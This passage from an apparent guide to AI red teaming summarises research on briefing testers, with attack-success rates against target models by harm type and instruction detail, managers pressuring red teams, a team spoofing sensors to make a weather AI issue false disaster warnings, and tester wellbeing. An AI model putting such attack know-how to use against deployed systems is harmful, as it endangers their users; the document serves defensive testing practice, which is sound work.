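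The retailer can widen her scope in steps, which should depend on evidence that she meets the standard for each level, not on how many months she has worked. She might start on a copy with invented customers, then test the live assistant's answers from a test account, then join a colleague on the application, and only later work on a copy of the pipeline. If she goes beyond her permission, she should return to the previous step while the team finds out why. But a newcomer who promptly admits that she opened a real customer's invoice by accident shouldn't be punished, because that would discourage others from reporting their mistakes.

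### Briefing a newcomer

If the retailer tells two newcomers to "look for offensive answers", they may spend a week on insults and never notice that the assistant pays refunds twice. Before testing how wording affects an AI attacker, Feffer and colleagues reviewed the instructions in 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them relying on people and 190 on automation. One instruction simply told testers to "make the AI behave badly". The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, the harm they named and whether they gave examples.

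For their experiment, they rewrote five sets of instructions for human testers to cover three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making ricin. That gave 45 versions (5 × 3 × 3). For each, an AI model wrote 100 attacks, software refined them, and the researchers used them on five target models. Another model scored the replies out of 10 and counted 6 or more as a success. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results:

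| Kind of harm | Broad | Narrower | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Success recovered with the most specific instructions only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, it fell as the instructions became narrower, perhaps partly because naming a severe harm makes a well-guarded model refuse. On one such model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 per cent with the broad instructions to about 5 per cent with either narrower version.

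Length also mattered, with short instructions leading to success 18.0 per cent of the time, medium ones 14.9 per cent and long ones 19.2 per cent. Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7 per cent, against 14.4 per cent for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a rate of 15.1 per cent, against 18.7 per cent for those that did not. The averages imply that only two of the five originals had examples, which makes it harder to rule out other differences between the originals as the cause.

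Feffer and colleagues also estimated that changing the kind of harm typically shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifts them by 1.31. They found the same main patterns when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker and then as the target.

The attacker was an AI model, so any advice for briefing human newcomers is a guess. The retailer might give them a broad goal for the first hour, such as finding ways the assistant could lose someone money or put them in danger, and then a list of specific harms. It could also include a worked example, but a different one for each newcomer in case they copy it. The result for definitions is a poor reason to leave them out. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may trigger a refusal, which is less of a worry with a human tester. Anyone measuring an attack also has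 to know what counts as success.

The retailer should also file the brief with the results. As Feffer and colleagues point out, an exercise can't show that a harm is absent if nobody asked the testers to look for it. If a manager later reads that a newcomer found no privacy problems, the brief will show whether she was asked to look for any.

### When managers want the defenders to win

A well-briefed newcomer can still fail if her employer doesn't want to hear what she finds. Ren and colleagues heard several examples in their interviews with 17 people in China. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team, working on weather-prediction software, reached a back door, paused the sensors that supplied the AI system, and made the system produce false disaster warnings. Managers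 at first thought the warnings might make good publicity. Once they understood the problem, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders couldn't fix the weakness because it lay in the system's basic design.

Timing helps explain this resistance. Eleven interviewees said red teaming began after the software was finished, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, any serious finding means expensive work and a late launch. Team size also matters. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns.

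Some organisations limited what testers looked for. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive words and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry on AI safety, reasoning that regulators would punish only the worst. Working closely with developers could also narrow the search, because testers who knew how a model had been trained tended to look where it already had defences. One manager assumed that engineers had fixed any attack documented online and told testers to skip those attacks. A newcomer should check that assumption, since old attacks are easy to try and criminals can read about them too.

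In one better example, a team testing an AI therapy service arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a user helping with the tests showed signs of distress. In another, a different company recruited especially aggressive users to work alongside its professional testers.

Ren and colleagues' study shows how such pressure works, but it can't show how common it is, because they found participants through social networks and personal introductions and didn't interview the managers in these stories. A newcomer on probation will find it hard to resist the pressure, especially if the person judging her readiness also wants the product to launch. The retailer could have the red team report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, and leave time for repairs between the test and the release. If managers decide to accept a flaw, one of them should sign a note explaining why. Ren and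 colleagues recommend testing throughout development and doing research with users, though they haven't tried either.

### Disturbing material and the people who see it

Most of the retailer's tests concern kettles and refunds, but a tester may also have to pretend to be a suicidal customer or check whether the assistant will produce violent pictures. Majumdar and colleagues report that harmful content and adversarial thinking can affect red teamers psychologically and make them less productive. Automating the attacks doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues had an AI model write their attacks but still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.

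Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological help. "We have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health," one tester said. Colleagues supported one another informally, though this left one person feeling partly to blame for harming the others. The strain seemed worst for those who worked with images and video, especially when they had to label large numbers of them.

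One woman said her company moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who complained got other work or left, and managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit. This is mainly one person's account of one employer, and only two of the 17 participants were women. But any employer could make the same mistake by giving the worst material to whoever complains least, and a newcomer who hopes for a permanent job may not complain at all.

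Many people who do this work aren't employees. Zhang and colleagues distinguish hired experts, contractors paid by the hour or task through outsourcing firms, gig workers who find single tasks on sites such as Prolific, and unpaid volunteers. Pay per task can discourage people from looking after themselves. A contractor who labels 60 replies an hour at 50 pence each loses £5 if she takes a ten-minute break after a distressing one. The retailer could pay contractors by the hour, including breaks, and give them the same access to counselling as its own staff.

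Zhang and colleagues suggest introducing disturbing material gradually and using software to turn realistic images into cartoons or paintings that testers can still judge. They present both as ideas for further research and report no trial of either. In their earlier work, some content moderators struggled to fit such tools into their routines. Writing in a fictional character's voice might also help, but nobody measured whether the practitioners who tried it felt better afterwards. None of these researchers compared testers who had a protection with similar testers who didn't, so an employer can't tell from their work which protections reduce distress.

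The retailer can still take simple precautions, such as describing the material to applicants before they volunteer, letting them refuse certain subjects without losing their place, and limiting the hours anyone spends on the worst of it. It could also test one protection itself by showing violent images in cartoon form on randomly chosen days and in their original form on the others for two months, with testers free to stop at any time. If testers rate their distress each evening and a second person checks a sample of their decisions, the retailer will learn whether the cartoons reduce distress and whether they hide anything testers needed to see.
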